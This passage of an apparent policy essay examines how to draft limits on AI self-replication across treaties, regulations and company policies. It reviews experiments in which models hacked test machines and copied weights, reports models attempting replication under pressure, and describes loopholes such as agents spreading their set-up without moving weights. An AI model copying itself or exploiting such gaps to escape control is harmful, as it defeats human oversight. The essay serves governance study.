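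Marcus's response is good evidence that a fuller proposal gives people more to reject, since he could support the short version but not the long one. ITIF opposed the idea of a ban, so better drafting would not have won it over. Reason's objection came two months later and depended on particular phrases, which the sponsors could rewrite.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. One milder proposal was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley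 and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a year earlier. It would let developers deploy advanced AI if they complied with a federal testing programme. Congress has not passed that bill either, so the severity of the Sanders bill can't be the only obstacle.

Passing the bill quickly may not have been the main purpose. Sanders told Semafor that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A bill can give candidates a position to defend in an election even if it never reaches a vote.

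The MIRI draft has had a quieter reception. The draft said that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and no government appears to have proposed adopting it. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 used none of its figures. Researchers have made more use of it. Finke, for example, started from its cap on computing power to work out how an agreement might end, which would have been much harder to do from a bare call to stop superintelligence.

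Complete texts save work mainly for people who want to reuse a part. Scher and colleagues made this easier by adding a staged version that starts from present conditions and builds up to the full treaty. A government could begin by tracking AI chips without first agreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The American bill combines its permanent ban with a pause, a licensing system and a new department, and within two months Casar began looking for a part to detach. A drafter who expects this should give each part its own definitions so that it still works on its own.

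## One limit written for five kinds of document

Even a limit that stands on its own needs different wording in a UN resolution, a company policy and a statute. Self-replication is a good example because it came first on the Beijing list, several governments have their own versions of the limit, and researchers have tested models for it. In its shortest form, the limit is that AI should not copy itself without human authorisation.

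### What counts as a copy

Developers routinely back up AI models, cloud services start extra copies of a chatbot when more people use it, and coding agents start more agents to share the work. A plain ban on copying would cover all of these.

*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, uses a narrower definition from earlier research: "a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality on an accessible device". This excludes backups, because nobody is running them, but includes the chatbot's extra copies. It might also exclude a copy that an AI system had compressed to fit a cheaper computer, because the compressed copy might not count as "equivalent".

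The word "itself" can also leave gaps in a rule against AI copying itself. In one experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the researchers had it install a copy of another developer's model instead. Read literally, the rule would not apply. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a different gap, in which an agent could spread its set-up to new computers while relying on a commercial model over the internet, so that no weights move. The model's developer could cut the agent off, but would have to notice it first.

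A workable definition might therefore be: "An unauthorised copy is a running copy of an AI system, or of the software and instructions that direct it, that an AI system starts without prior permission from both the system's operator and the owner of the computer."

### Who gives permission, and when

The definition requires permission from the computer's owner because human authorisation can come from a criminal. If a hacker tells a model to spread through a hospital's network, the short form of the limit doesn't forbid it. The definition also requires the operator's permission, because otherwise an agent could rent a server and argue that the server's owner had agreed.

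Permission has to come before a copy is made, because the copy may be out of reach by the time anybody refuses permission. A cloud company can't have an engineer approve new copies every time its chatbot gets busy, so it could give standing permission for, say, up to 500 copies on its own servers until the end of the month. That limit should include copies made by other copies. In another Palisade run, a model spread to three more computers in under three hours after one instruction and no further human input.

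None of this prevents an AI system from misleading an employee into giving permission. Requiring written permission would at least leave a record for an investigator.

### Five drafts

The following drafts are illustrations, and their figures are invented.

- **UN resolution paragraph (illustration):** "*Calls upon* Member States to take appropriate measures, in accordance with their national laws, to prevent artificial intelligence systems from copying themselves without prior human authorisation."
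- **Company threshold (illustration):** "If a model starts a working copy on another computer in at least 10% of attempts in our replication test, leaving out attempts that it refuses, we will not release it until an outside reviewer confirms that our safeguards prevent unauthorised copies."
- **Regulation (illustration):** "A provider shall not release an AI system that reaches the replication score in the Annex, or use it internally except for tests on a closed network, unless the system has the safeguards listed there. The Authority may test any system, order its withdrawal and fine the provider up to 3% of annual turnover."
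- **Treaty article (illustration):** "Each State Party undertakes never to use an AI system to make unauthorised copies, and shall prohibit and prevent any person under its jurisdiction or control from doing so or from running a system that does. It shall require developers to carry out the tests in the Annex. Tests on closed networks that it has declared to the Secretariat are exempt. The Secretariat may inspect data centres, and the Conference of the Parties may require a Party to shut down a system and its copies."
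- **Joint statement by two governments (illustration):** "The two leaders affirmed that human beings should control whether AI systems copy themselves. Each government will promptly inform the other if it learns that an AI system is spreading without authorisation."

| | UN resolution | Company threshold | Regulation | Treaty article | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | All UN members | The company | Providers | States, which must then bind people and firms | Two governments |
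| Act | Failing to take measures | Releasing the model | Releasing the system or using it internally | Making unauthorised copies, or running a system that does | Giving up human control; failing to inform the other side |
| Trigger | Any copying without authorisation | 10% success in the company's test | The score in the Annex | An actual unauthorised copy; developers must also test | News of a system spreading |
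| Exceptions | None stated, but national law decides what is "appropriate" | Safeguards that a reviewer accepts | Listed safeguards; closed tests | Declared closed tests | None |
| Checker | Nobody | A reviewer the company picks | The regulator | National authorities and the Secretariat | Each other |
| Consequence | None | Delayed release | Withdrawal and a fine | Compulsory shutdown | Political embarrassment |

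A diplomat in New York could accept the resolution paragraph with short instructions from the capital, because "calls upon" creates no duty and "in accordance with their national laws" lets the country continue what it already does. A government could comply by pointing to its law against hacking. The paragraph has no room for a definition of "copy", so each state would supply its own.

A company's chief executive could accept the threshold because the company could keep selling its product with safeguards in place. But the companies' recent record is discouraging. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, their report on the Palisade experiments, that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards. OpenAI has moved replication to a research category that does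 not hold up releases. A company threshold also binds only the company that wrote it, so it does not restrict people who download a rival's model.

To adopt the regulation, a minister needs a regulator that can test models. The EU has one, but Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere, a minister would have to ask for a budget and new staff along with the rule. The safeguards exception also gives up the absolute ban, and a provider that never sells in the country may escape the rule.

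The treaty article would need more than the foreign minister's agreement. Air and colleagues note that groups aligned with states have reasons to deploy self-spreading AI, for example to collect intelligence, so an intelligence agency may object to "never to use". Negotiators could win the agency over with a national security exemption, but the treaty would then leave out some of the most capable potential offenders. It would also take years.

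Two leaders' security advisers could clear the joint statement much faster. Britain and Germany issued one on the safe development of advanced AI in June 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A statement by the United States and China would cover the countries where most frontier developers are based, though it would not bind those developers or a later president. The promise to inform the other side is the most useful part, because a government that finds an unknown AI system spreading through its networks might otherwise take it for an attack.

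### "Able to" or "does"

The treaty article prohibits actual copying, while the regulation applies to any system able to copy, even if it never has. Published evaluations give very different results for actual copying and for the ability to copy.

The newest paper is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026). They found that GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Small models completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

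The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines on a closed network in four of five trials. The machines imitated cheap Android devices and had an opening that required no login, so the researchers acknowledge that success rates outside the laboratory would be no higher and could be lower. The devices were also too small to hold the model that directed the copying, which worked from another server. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. A regulator enforcing a rule against AI "copying itself" would face the same dispute. The definition above settles part of it by covering any AI system that another one starts, wherever the directing model runs, but it doesn't settle whether an unprotected device is a fair test.

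Air and colleagues set a harder task in May 2026, in which models had to break into a second computer, install a working model there and get it to answer requests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, copied its own weights in 33% of attempts. The researchers had built the target computers with simple flaws and no defences. A security expert told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that copying a full language model takes far more resources than spreading a small computer worm. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large transfers are routine where companies run AI, so one more might not stand out.

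The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more of the process, but on older models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate on 11 tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping those copies running. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

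In all these tests, the researchers told the models what to do. The institute defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, and it had seen no model attempt that. So far, no model in the institute's tests would have broken a rule about what a model "does", but a rule about what it is "able to" do could already apply to models on people's own computers. What a model does also depends on the situation, however. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers.

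A "does" rule suits the treaty because states can investigate an incident without agreeing on a test, but it applies only once a copy exists. An "able to" rule applies earlier but depends on tests that are easy to challenge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed pointed in opposite directions. The review covered models only up to mid-2025, so the experiments by Palisade and Anthropic may well have changed the evidence. Its more lasting point is that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Nobody should release a model onto the internet to see how far it spreads. A law that required proof of real-world replication would therefore apply only after the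 harm it was meant to prevent, so a drafter has to accept a simplified test as evidence.

### When models already meet the trigger

Qwen3.6-27B would cross the company threshold of 10% by a wide margin, so the text would no longer be a precaution and would lead to a dispute over existing products. A ministry that expected to approve a rule for the future would hear from companies that depend on the models. An order to withdraw a model with public weights would achieve little.

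The trigger would also affect countries differently. Qwen and GLM-5.2 are Chinese models with public weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on servers they control. An exception for safeguards would therefore favour the American companies, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that this was intended. An outright ban on the ability would restrict both sides, which is fairer but gives both a reason to refuse.

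Campaigners also face an awkward choice over whether to cite the results as proof of urgency, because a limit that models cross without consequence begins to look empty. When Fudan University researchers declared the line crossed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), OpenAI and Google still rated their own models at the lowest level of risk, and no government treated the announcement as a breach.

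Raising the trigger above current models would reassure the companies but seem to permit everything they have already built. Two levels would work better. Models that can copy themselves to an undefended computer, as several already can, would need monitoring and incident reports. Models that can get into a well-defended computer, and whose copies can then do the same, could not be released without proven safeguards. Existing products would face new duties instead of a ban, and governments could agree on the stricter level before many companies had something to lose from it.

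### A fixed principle and a changeable annex

Whatever level governments choose in 2026 will soon be out of date. Drafters could follow the chemical weapons treaty by fixing the principle and putting the details in an annex:

| Main text, which changes only by ratification | Annex, which changes by a faster procedure |
|---|---|
| The ban on unauthorised copies | The test, including how well the target computers are defended |
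| Who must give permission, and that it comes first | The number of attempts and the treatment of refusals |
| Exemptions, including any for security agencies | The scores that trigger each duty |
| Powers to inspect and shut down | The safeguards that developers must install |

Even minor-looking entries in the annex can decide a case. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 attempts it did not refuse, or 19%. It refused another 77, and counting those as failures lowers its score to 7%. With a trigger of 10%, the rule would apply only if refusals were left out. It would make sense to leave them out for models with public weights, since users can retrain such a model to stop refusing. For a model on a company's own servers, refusals are a safeguard and could count in its favour. The number of attempts matters too, because with only 47, statistical error alone means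 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

Control of the annex is therefore important enough to contest. Developers know the models best but would be setting limits on their own products. Diplomats from every member state would have more legitimacy, but the next generation of models might make a test obsolete before they agreed on it. National AI institutes have the expertise, though each answers to its own government, and few countries have one that can test frontier models.

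The chemical treaty's 90-day procedure, which a single objection can hold up, is probably too slow for AI. One compromise would let a committee of those institutes propose changes, which would take effect after 30 days unless, say, a third of the parties objected. A state that hosts frontier developers would want more protection, such as a rule that at least one host state must support any stricter score. Other states could then demand the same condition for looser scores.

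The old annex should stay in force until the parties agree on a new one. If its scores expired, any government that disliked the ban could disable it by blocking new ones.

The committee would also have to keep part of its work secret. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them. But a government might then have to order a company to withdraw a product because of a test its officials had never seen. It would help if each party could send a few security-cleared experts to watch the tests, which would be much easier to arrange among ten countries than among 190.
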